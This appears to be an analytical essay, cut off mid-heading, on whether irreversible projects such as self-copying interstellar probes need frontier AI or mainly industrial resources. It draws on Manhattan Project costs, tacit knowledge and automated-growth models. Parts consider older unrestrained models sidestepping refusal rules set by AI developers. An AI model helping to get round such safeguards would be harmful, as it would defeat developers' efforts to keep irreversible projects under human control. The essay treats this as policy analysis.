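# Do irreversible civilizational projects need frontier AI, or mainly industrial resources?

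## What makes a project irreversible, and what can hold it back

An irreversible project, as used here, is one that nobody can stop, recall or undo once it passes a certain point. A few such projects could settle the future of civilization for good. Someone could send self-copying machines to other stars, claim most of the Sun's energy, or lock in a political regime so that it very probably lasts for a very long time. No one has carried out such a project, partly because nobody knows how to build some of the machines, and partly because the energy, materials, rockets and labor do not exist at the necessary scale. How much each project is held back by missing knowledge or by missing resources varies, and this matters for AI policy.

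The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity postpone such steps while it works out what it wants, a pause MacAskill calls the long reflection. In 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill pictures perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, during which nobody sets off for the stars. The argument is that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still considered slavery justified, so people today probably hold some views that are just as bad, and it would be better to find out which ones before spreading them across the galaxy. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), as *What is existential security* explains, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, then acts on the result.

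There is no agreement on how long the pause should last. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposals ranging from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill). A more recent essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, argues that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole idea is a bad one. In excerpts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that holding back irreversible change for centuries would take an intrusive world government, and that people who grew used to it might never end it.

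AI developers could help society postpone irreversible steps by building systems that decline to work on them. There is some precedent for this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes the reversibility of a harm among the factors a model should weigh. It also states that some tasks are so dangerous that a model should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the *California Law Review*, quotes another line from the document, which states that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks.

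Rules like these govern only the models trained on them. Someone may have a copy of an older unrestrained model, which is less capable than frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) but does not refuse to help with irreversible projects. Whether that model makes the rules ineffective depends on what the project lacked without it.

### Recalled, overtaken, outvoted

Three tests separate irreversible projects from ones that are merely expensive to undo.

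- Recalled: can the people who started the project call it back or switch it off?
- Overtaken: can people who start later, with better technology, catch up or get there first?
- Outvoted: can the rest of society later override whoever runs the project, by votes, courts or force?

A project is irreversible when the answer to all of them is no. A single yes leaves a way out.

Voyager 1, the NASA probe that left Earth in 1977, cannot be recalled, but it counts as a reversible mission here because its launch closed off no options. On November 18, 2026, it reached a distance of one light-day, about 25.9 billion kilometers, as Jspace News reported in *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). A command now takes 24 hours to arrive, and the probe has no means of changing speed, so nobody will ever bring it home. However, a reasonably fast successor would overtake it. At about 61,000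 kilometers an hour, it will make its first near pass of another star around the year 40,272, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *NASA's Voyager 1 probe* (2026), at a distance of 1.7 light-years. It also holds nothing that people on Earth might want to take back.

A probe headed for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, at 20 percent of the speed of light might carry machinery for building copies of itself from local rock. A radio signal could in principle recall it, since the signal travels faster than any probe. Recall works only if the builders included a command to turn back or shut down, and builders who wanted their project to be permanent would leave that command out.

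Overtaking takes a little mathematics. The astrophysicist René Heller studied it from the point of view of a mission planner who worries about launching too early. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017), Heller supposes that the top speed of vehicles doubles every h years. If the trip would take T years today, a crew that waits t years before leaving arrives after

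t + T / 2^(t/h)

years in all. The waiting term grows while the travel term shrinks, and the sum is smallest when the remaining trip has come down to h / ln 2. From the steam locomotive of 1804 to Voyager 1, Heller finds a doubling time of 15 years, which puts that figure at about 21.6 years. For a trip of 100 years it pays to wait 33 years and arrive after 55. For a trip already shorter than about 22 years, waiting gains nothing, because no later craft on the same trend arrives sooner. With relativity included, the break-even speed for Alpha Centauri comes out at 19.6 percent of the speed of light.

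*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes the incessant obsolescence postulate, which holds that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will get there first. This is a nuisance for mission planners, but it gives them a reason to wait, which is a safety margin for anyone who fears irreversible steps. Heller's result implies that this reason disappears once probes can reach about a fifth of the speed of light. The exact figure is uncertain. Heller assumes growth of 4.7 percent a year but does not claim that the trend will continue, and an earlier calculation by Andrew Kennedy, which assumed 1.4 percent, gave far longer waits.

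The speed of light sets a firmer limit on pursuit. The probe needs 21.5 years to reach Alpha Centauri and light needs 4.3, so even a pursuer travelling at nearly the speed of light would have to leave within about 17 years of the launch to catch the probe before it arrives. If the probe travelled at 90 percent of the speed of light, the pursuer would have less than six months to leave.

The last test is whether the people behind the probe can still be outvoted, and that depends on whether the probe can copy itself. A gram-sized camera flying past Alpha Centauri at the same speed would be just as hard to catch, but it would hardly matter because it would claim nothing. A self-copying probe takes possession of a planetary system and can build whatever it needs to keep it. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, expect competing groups in space either to flee at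 a significant fraction of light speed or to expand en masse and claim as many resources as they can. A group that flees is out of reach of any later decision, and one that expands can become stronger than the people who would like to overrule it. The self-copying probe therefore fails every test once its head start is long enough.

Distance gives less protection to projects closer to Earth. Opponents can reach a regime or a solar energy monopoly, so its permanence depends mostly on whether they can still gather enough votes or force to end it.

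### What a project needs

Design capability means the ability to invent, adapt and debug the technology a project needs. It helps to consider the ability to run that technology too, and to assess each ability separately, because an older model may be good at one and hopeless at another.

Inventing means finding the first working design. It needs to happen only once, and after that the design can spread to builders who don't have to be as clever as its inventor. A frontier model would seem to have its largest advantage in inventing.

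Adapting and debugging means getting a known design to work in a new place, with other materials, and finding out why the prototype fails. For example, on November 14, 2026, Voyager 1's radio signal began to arrive without data. Because the signal still reached Earth, engineers could infer that the antenna was pointing the right way and the transmitter worked. They also knew that an onboard computer had caused the same symptom in 2023. But each check takes at least two days, Jspace News notes, because the command and the reply take a day each. Better engineers would need fewer checks but could not make each one faster, and the same is true of much debugging in the physical world.

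Operating means running, scheduling and repairing the finished system day to day. It requires reliability more than originality, and a large project may need thousands of competent operators for decades.

Irreversible projects also need industrial resources: energy, materials, machines, launch capacity and physical labor, human or robotic. A project with opponents to subdue needs armed force as well. A model can advise on how to get these things, but advice alone does not supply them.

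### Finding the binding constraint

A project is usually short of several things at once, and the largest shortage is not always the one holding it back. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments of poor countries to look for the constraint whose removal would raise growth the most, instead of working through long lists of reforms. For example, abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do almost nothing for growth if firms see little worth investing in.

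The same method works for projects, with the completion date in place of growth. An input is the binding constraint if increasing it alone would bring completion forward, while increasing the others would not.

Suppose a project has to put 1,000 tonnes of equipment into orbit, and its owner can launch 100 tonnes a year. The engineers need three years to finish the design, but launches can begin before they finish, so the project takes ten years. An AI that finished the design in a month would not change the completion date, whereas doubling the launch rate would cut the time to five years. At 400 tonnes a year, the launches would take two and a half years, and the three years of design work would become the bottleneck. The same AI would then save six months, after which launch capacity would again be the limit.

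In real cases, inputs can substitute for one another. Heller calculates that if the whole output of the Three Gorges Dam in China, 22.5 gigawatts, went into a probe's motion for 100 seconds, a 1-kilogram probe would reach 0.7 percent of the speed of light and a 10-gram probe would reach 7.1 percent. Making the probe a hundred times lighter raises its speed as much as using a hundred times the energy. Anyone who wants to call energy the binding constraint therefore has to check first whether a better design would need less of it.

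All of this assumes that somebody can make the equipment work. If nobody can, the project can't be completed, however many rockets are available. The capability threshold is the level of AI ability above which a project becomes possible. Above that level, extra ability can only make the project faster, and only while design is the bottleneck. A model two years behind the frontier is therefore inadequate if the threshold lies between its ability and the frontier's. If it is already past the threshold, using it instead of a frontier model may delay the project very little.

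The threshold can also fall. Once someone publishes a working design, a model only has to adapt it. An owner with many machines can test many variants, so a weaker model may succeed by trial and error where an owner with fewer machines would need a stronger one. Any estimate of the threshold has to include what the user has besides the model.

### Four possible answers

With these distinctions, the question about the older unrestrained model has four possible answers.

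- The model is too weak. The project stays impossible whatever its user owns, and the model is irrelevant. This answer can expire, because today's frontier models will be older models in a few years.
- The model is able enough, and its user already holds the resources. Then it suffices, and the refusals of every other AI system protect nobody from this user.
- Resources bind, and the model cannot create them. Whoever owns the industry decides, and a watch on factories and launch sites would do more good than restrictions on models.
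- Resources bind, but the model can grow them, for instance by running factories that build more factories, so that the stock of machines doubles again and again. Then it suffices, only more slowly.

In that last situation, it matters a good deal how much slower the project is. A fifty-year project doesn't threaten a five-year reflection, but it would be finished long before a 10,000-year reflection had properly begun. Slow growth also gives other people time to notice and intervene before the point of no return. Each of the cases below, from the atomic bomb to a permanent political regime, falls under one of these four answers.

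## The atomic bomb: the cost of design and the cost of material

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a good first case because its accounts list design and industry separately. Scientists designed the weapons at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, came from enormous plants that produced enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the estimated spending through the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

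| Item | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188.4 | 62.9% |
| Hanford | 390.1 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials, mostly raw uranium | 103.4 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74.1 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 69.7 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1.4% |
| Total | 1,889.6 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together received 83.5 percent of the money, about $21 for every dollar that went to Los Alamos. The ratio depends somewhat on what one counts, but the gap remains very large. Oak Ridge's total includes a research laboratory, a headquarters and utilities, and counting only its three enrichment plants lowers the share for making fissile material to 74 percent. Adding the other research to Los Alamos raises the design share to 7.6 percent.

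In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) concludes from the same figures that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Nearly three-quarters of the money went into building the system, and the rest into running it. Around 130,000 people took part, a little under 0.1 percent of the American population, and the project used roughly 0.9 percent of the country's electricity. Wellerstein also thinks Germany came nowhere near a bomb because it never built an industrial program, although its scientists were not very far behind in their understanding.

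The United States could afford all this fairly easily. It spent about three times as much on tanks.

### Why the shares understate design

A table of costs can't show which input was the binding constraint, because lack of an inexpensive input can still delay or stop the whole project. Without a working design, the metal the plants produced at great expense would have been unusable.

The plant spending in the table also includes a good deal of design work, because engineers had to invent the enrichment plants and the accounts put that work under Oak Ridge. Nobody knew at the start which way of enriching uranium would work best, so the project paid for several. The two largest enrichment plants, which used different methods, cost about half a billion dollars each. The heavy water plants were a backup that the project hardly used during the war. Someone who had known the best method in advance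 could probably have saved several hundred million dollars, which is several times the budget of Los Alamos.

So 3.9 percent is better read as the price of one design laboratory than as the contribution of design to the bomb.

### Designing it a second time

Twenty years later, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, tested how much of the design work an outsider could repeat. Its Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next, ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The laboratory hired young physicists with new doctorates and little or no background in nuclear physics and asked them to design a nuclear weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

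According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use only published literature, unclassified technical help and time on the laboratory's computers, and they had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions would not reveal anything. The goal was a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations."

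The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year. It took three, although the physicists worked part-time and spent only about three person-years in total. They might have finished sooner with an easier design. They chose a difficult one partly because it was a more interesting problem, and two reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

The physicists submitted their design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Nobody built the weapon, and they spent months briefing officials without knowing whether they had succeeded. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that it would have exploded with a force on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

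An appendix to their report also estimated the cost of the material. A reactor and the processing plants would take about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Even at a generous $50,000 a year per physicist, the design work comes to $150,000, or one four-hundredth of the construction cost. For a small country in the 1960s, it seems that resources were the binding constraint and that a cleverer designer would have made little difference.

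That conclusion needs some care, because the experiment tested only whether the physicists could design a bomb on paper. They did not have to produce any material, run a plant, machine a part or find out why a prototype failed, and they assumed that the country had the laboratories and workshops it needed. Frank put all three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of literature published since the first one.

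### The skill that nobody wrote down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that a design on paper leaves out essential tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but almost nobody can explain how. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

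The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes the evidence, which is mostly historical. Before Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to go there because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the original project.

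These cases show that even with a very good description of a working device, some of the best physicists in Europe still had to learn how to build one. But the Soviet Union was also rebuilding after a devastating war and had to create a plutonium industry from nothing, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so the four years don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a state willing to take short cuts might build a crude weapon reasonably quickly.

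Libya is a clearer example because it had both money and equipment. Muammar Gaddafi's government spent enormous sums on its nuclear program, but almost nothing worked, not even the phones and photocopiers, according to War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. Staff left some equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of a research reactor because nobody could filter the water. Libya lacked competent operators and an organization that could run a large technical project.

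### When a better design shrinks the factory

The cost of material, assumed fixed so far, can fall dramatically with a better design, as the gas centrifuge shows. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Manhattan Project favored this method at first, and in 1941 gave it nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the method later used in its most expensive plant. A single laboratory at the University of Virginia did the centrifuge work but could not make the machines reliable, and the project dropped them in 1944.

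A group of captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union, including Gernot Zippe, solved the centrifuge problem in the early 1950s. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) draws on research by R. Scott Kemp, an expert on nuclear proliferation, who found that the solution needed no special materials and relied mostly on engineering ideas from around 1900. If Kemp is right, the Manhattan Project could have had working centrifuges with a better designer. Wellerstein calls that a bold conclusion, and it is hard to prove what a wartime laboratory might have done with better ideas.

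The centrifuge's effect on industry is easier to measure. Centrifuges use about 2 percent of the energy that gaseous diffusion does, according to the uranium producer Cameco. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* reports that France replaced its diffusion plant with a centrifuge plant that began commercial operation in 2011. Kemp counts at least twenty countries that have built or acquired centrifuge technology.

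Better design can substitute for industrial resources here, as it can with Heller's lighter probes, which need a hundredth of the energy. Industry was the binding constraint on the bomb only for the enrichment methods people knew how to use. A better designer in 1941 might have saved a large part of the Oak Ridge budget.

The centrifuge also became easier to reproduce as ordinary manufacturing improved. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp describes a study of 21 centrifuge programs and concludes that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. A few countries still struggled to run a research program at all, and Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq.

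### Plenty of money and still no machine

Some technologies don't get easier to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's best weapons. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to bring its fighter jets up to the American standard despite spying, reverse engineering and a huge industrial base. Gilli and Gilli argue that China had more trouble because weapons have become so complex that copying no longer saves much time or money.

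The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out, for example, that a jet engine failure rate of 0.1 percent is too high for a fighter with only one engine. The countries that produce these engines have built up the necessary expertise over decades, according to CSIS's *Powering Proliferation*. A stolen drawing would show the shape of a part, but not all the ways earlier parts had failed.

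More recent evidence comes from lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China has tried hard to build its own. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a program said to involve more than 3,000 researchers, which Reuters called China's "Manhattan Project," and a $47.5 billion state fund that Beijing is directing toward lithography and chip-design software. The original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2012 prices.

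In early 2025, the program finished a prototype that can generate EUV light, but by mid-2026 it had not printed a wafer. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt light source; ASML's production machines use about 600 watts. Li (2026) puts the Langdao Silex source three to five years from mass production in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. The experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years.

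China has done better with an older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet lithography. A state-owned company began making these machines in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But Tom's Hardware puts the planned output for the year at about five machines, against roughly 130 from ASML. The comparable ASML model dates from 2008.

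In the short run, China lacks components as well as know-how. Many parts for the older machines still come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production. But China depends on those suppliers largely because its own firms haven't yet learned to make components of the same quality, so the shortage of this industrial resource is largely a result of missing know-how.

### What carries over to projects run by AI

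The physicists at Livermore already knew that a bomb could work and only had to work out how, whereas Los Alamos had to find out whether it was possible. An AI model that reuses a proven design also has the easier task. But nobody has yet sent a self-copying probe to another star or surrounded the Sun with collectors, so whoever tries first will be closer to the position of Los Alamos. How little effort the Nth Country design took is therefore a poor guide to how capable an AI would have to be for those projects, at least until someone has done them once.

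MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention argument applies only partly to AI, because it depends on practical skills being held by people, who retire and die. If an AI system learned to run a difficult machine, its skills would be stored in a file that its owner could copy to a thousand machines and back up, so they would be much harder to lose and much easier to spread.

The first copy of an AI still has to learn what ASML's engineers know. They have not published all of it, and some of it comes only from running equipment and seeing what breaks. Simulation can shorten that process. In 1995, American weapons designers insisted that their software, some of it a million lines long, could not replace human judgment, but that is weak evidence about what AI with modern simulations can do. Where simulation falls short, an AI needs real machines to practice on.

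The cost table may be the part of this history that applies least to future projects. Oak Ridge produced uranium but couldn't build a second plant. That would have required another large construction workforce and another large budget, no matter how much weapon design improved. If a factory could build most of a second factory and the robots to staff it, its owner would have to pay the full cost of only the first.

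## An automated economy that builds its own factories and workers

Factories already make most of what goes into other factories, but they can't make workers, who take about twenty years to grow up. If AI and robots could do the work, an owner with a small industrial base could keep reinvesting its output until the base was large enough for almost any project. The AI would only need to be about as capable as people and reasonably cheap.

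Damon Binder, a physicist and researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has calculated how fast such an economy could grow. Binder's four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts from today's production methods and at first changes only who does the work.

### How fast factories can make factories

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) takes its data from input-output tables, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. The entries for aluminum smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion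 tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

A hypothetical economy that makes only machines shows how such figures yield a growth rate. Producing $1.00 worth of machines a year uses up $0.50 worth as ingredients and wears out another $0.05 worth. That leaves $0.45 worth to add to the stock of machines. If it takes $0.60 worth of installed machines to produce $1.00 worth a year, the stock can grow at a rate of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 a year.

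The mathematician John von Neumann solved the same problem for an economy with many industries. Let x be the list of their outputs. For each dollar of output, let A be the goods used up as ingredients, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment required. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The self-reproduction rate is the largest g that satisfies this equation without negative outputs. It is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The solution also gives the mix of industries needed to grow that fast, which matters because extra steel is no use to an economy short of machine tools.

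At a rate of 0.79 a year, the economy ends the year 2.2 times as large. It grows by more than 79 percent because the new machines start producing before the year is over. Its doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / 0.79 = 0.88 years.

Binder finds that if labor cost nothing, the American economy of 2017 could have grown at a rate of 0.61 a year with its plants running their usual hours. Running every plant around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, with realistic stops for maintenance, raises the rate to 0.85. Other rich countries have similar rates. The figures below assume round-the-clock running unless stated otherwise.

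### Paying for robots and computers

Binder adds two more industries to the tables to account for the cost of making robots and computers. The central case assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost without a break. At $30 an hour, 8,760 hours of work a year is worth about $260,000, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks.

For computing, Binder uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A current server with eight AI chips performs about thirty times as many. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so his estimate is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

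With both costs included, growth falls only from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing, the rate drops to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to 18 months. Binder calls the effect of a tenfold cost increase not significant, which understates it, since growth slows by about 40 percent. But doubling every 18 months is still far faster than any economy has grown.

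Robots and data centers account for only about 2 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix, which is why growth does not fall further. Construction makes up 19.5 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in the United States today, and machinery makes up 17.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent.

Chips may hold growth back more than their share of the cost suggests. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers a world in which AI does all the engineering and planning but there are no humanoid robots. In that world, ASML could still make only about 65 EUV machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, because it depends on specialized suppliers with limits of their own.

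Binder responds to this kind of objection by arguing that chip production is a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that building more chip plants can compensate for long lead times, but admits not having studied the industry in detail. The small share is weak reassurance, because a small part of a project can still be essential, as Los Alamos was to the Manhattan Project despite its small share of the budget.

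Chips would probably become a problem after several doublings rather than at the start. On Binder's central assumption, controlling 20 million robots takes about 5 million of today's AI chips, and controlling 200 million would take over 50 million. An actor who could not buy from ASML or its customers would face the problem immediately and would have to develop its own chipmaking equipment, as China has spent years trying to do.

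### Whether AI can do the work

The whole calculation assumes what Binder calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any work people do, including physical work, at a competitive cost. In August 2026, Binder wrote that current systems were not close to AGI and that attempts to automate Binder's own job had failed. Any older unrestrained model is even further from AGI.

The capability threshold for this case is therefore roughly human level across mining, construction, manufacturing and energy. The AI doesn't need to be able to replace doctors or babysitters. An older model that falls short of the threshold can help its owner run factories, but a shortage of workers will keep limiting growth. An older model that reaches it is enough to start the growth, even if frontier models are far more capable.

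Robots in 2026 are fairly cheap but can't do most jobs. The Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for its child-sized humanoid, the G1, and Tesla reportedly hopes to cut the price of its adult-sized Optimus to $20,000, Binder notes. The best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can also direct robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs.

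Binder thinks control has been the main obstacle, because the hardware has long been good. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. This argument is convincing for factory work but less so for repairs in awkward places, where the operator often relies on touch.

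*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) starts from an estimate of about 10,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025 and a scenario in which there are a billion by 2050. The number would have to double every 18 months for 25 years. People still organize the manufacturing in that scenario.

Zaccone and colleagues treat robots that build robots as a separate process, which reinforces itself only if robots build new robots faster than they wear out. If a robot lasts five years, every five robots must together build more than one new robot a year. No data exist on how soon robots might do this.

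AI could raise production before then by directing human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes workers carrying phones or sensors so that an AI can watch and advise them. It estimates that this might raise output about tenfold. More productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The estimate is rough, and the gain comes only once, since AI can't increase the number of people. Even so, an actor with a large workforce and no robots could gain a lot from a model that thinks well but has no physical skills.

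Some economists doubt that automation will ever be complete enough for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the slowest tasks, the weak links, hold back total output. In one version of this idea, output is the harmonic mean of the speeds of ten equally important tasks. If machines did nine tasks infinitely fast and people did the tenth at the old speed, output would rise only tenfold.

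When Jones and Tonetti fit their model to past data and project it forward, growth accelerates, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19 percent higher by 2060. The next 75 years look much the same even in a scenario where output eventually becomes infinite. They call these numbers very preliminary, mainly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over.

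This contradicts Binder less than it seems to, because Binder's analysis starts after AI has taken over all tasks, while Jones and Tonetti derive the pace of automation from seventy years in which machines took over tasks gradually. If AI learns new tasks much faster than earlier machines did, Jones and Tonetti's timetable no longer applies, but the argument about weak links still does.

Binder replies that people replaced by machines can move to the remaining work. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and Binder expects that someone would have automated the rest by then. That may be true of the whole world, but a single actor that started with 1 percent of the world's industry and grew 20-fold while everyone else stood still would reach only about 17 percent before stalling.

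*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) raises a different worry, that machines may take over physical work much later than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as algebra. In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, so machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

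The 92-year figure seems to come partly from a unit error. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 as about 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 operations per year, which is about 30 million times less. With the larger figure and everything else unchanged, the wait for physical work falls to about six years. But the example covers only about 500,000 workers, and automating a whole economy would take longer.

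Bara's estimate of how much computing robots need is a more serious problem for Binder. Bara puts dexterous movement and navigation at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and Binder's central case uses the bottom of that range. At the top, each robot would need a thousand times as much computing as Binder assumes. Binder accepts that this could greatly slow growth, but expects computing costs to fall quickly enough that the slowdown would not last.

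### Mines, building sites and consumers

Binder adds the other obstacles one at a time. Each row of the table includes the ones above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mines that need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |
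| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Mines need more equipment as the best deposits run out. The average copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. But Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, and manufacturers could often switch to more plentiful materials, such as aluminum wire instead of copper.

Oil is a bigger problem, because there isn't enough left to build an economy five times the size of today's. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that replaced fossil fuels altogether would grow more slowly than the table suggests, even before accounting for construction delays. At projected 2030 costs, the growth rate is 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder agrees with critics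 that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar figure is probably too high.

Construction delays mean more lost output in a fast-growing economy, because materials sitting on a building site could have been used to make more machines. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The table uses an assumed average delay of six months before buildings produce anything, and one month for equipment. If the delay for buildings were two years instead, growth would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48 a year, even without the mining costs.

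Consumption makes the largest difference, and it is the obstacle that an actor with an irreversible project could most easily avoid. The last row of the table uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. But someone who wanted factories for a project would not need customers and could reinvest nearly everything. Competition also favors reinvestment. If two economies started at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 a year, one that reinvested all its output would be about twice as large after two years as one that reinvested half.

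### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economies make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow at these rates immediately. Binder models the shift with the same American data, simplified to 71 industries, and requires that consumption never fall below its present level. Machinery and metals double within months. Energy grows the slowest of the critical industries because it is already large and power plants are expensive. If owners reinvest half of all output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. In a version without delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

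A simpler model in the same series is more relevant to an actor short of resources. In this model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of national income into an automated sector each year, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent. Investing 130 times less money delays the doubling by only about seven years, because 130-fold growth takes about seven doublings.

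The model probably overstates what very small actors could do. In input-output tables, an industry a thousandth of the size needs a thousandth of every input, but nobody can build a chip plant at a thousandth of the usual size. A small actor would have to buy chips and other specialized goods from outside until it could afford its own plants, and sellers could refuse.

A common objection to forecasts of rapid growth is that businesses often take decades to make full use of a new technology. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster, because hiring them would be more like hiring skilled staff than learning to use a new kind of machine. Even a delay of a few years would not stop the growth. An actor that owns the factories has even less reason to wait, because it doesn't need to persuade anyone else to adopt the technology.

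Davidson and Hadshar also estimate a doubling time of about a year for robots built with current physical technology, using two methods. The first starts from American manufacturing, whose output in 2022 was worth about half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, the sector could in principle reproduce its capital in two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

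The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years because new factories take longer than five months to build and rushing them is expensive. It then lowers the estimate to about one year because AI would replace expensive human planning.

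The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method and put less weight on the second method. They also conclude at one point that the doubling time is likely to be "on the order of a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at some point doubled about every two years.

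### Older methods and flimsier machines

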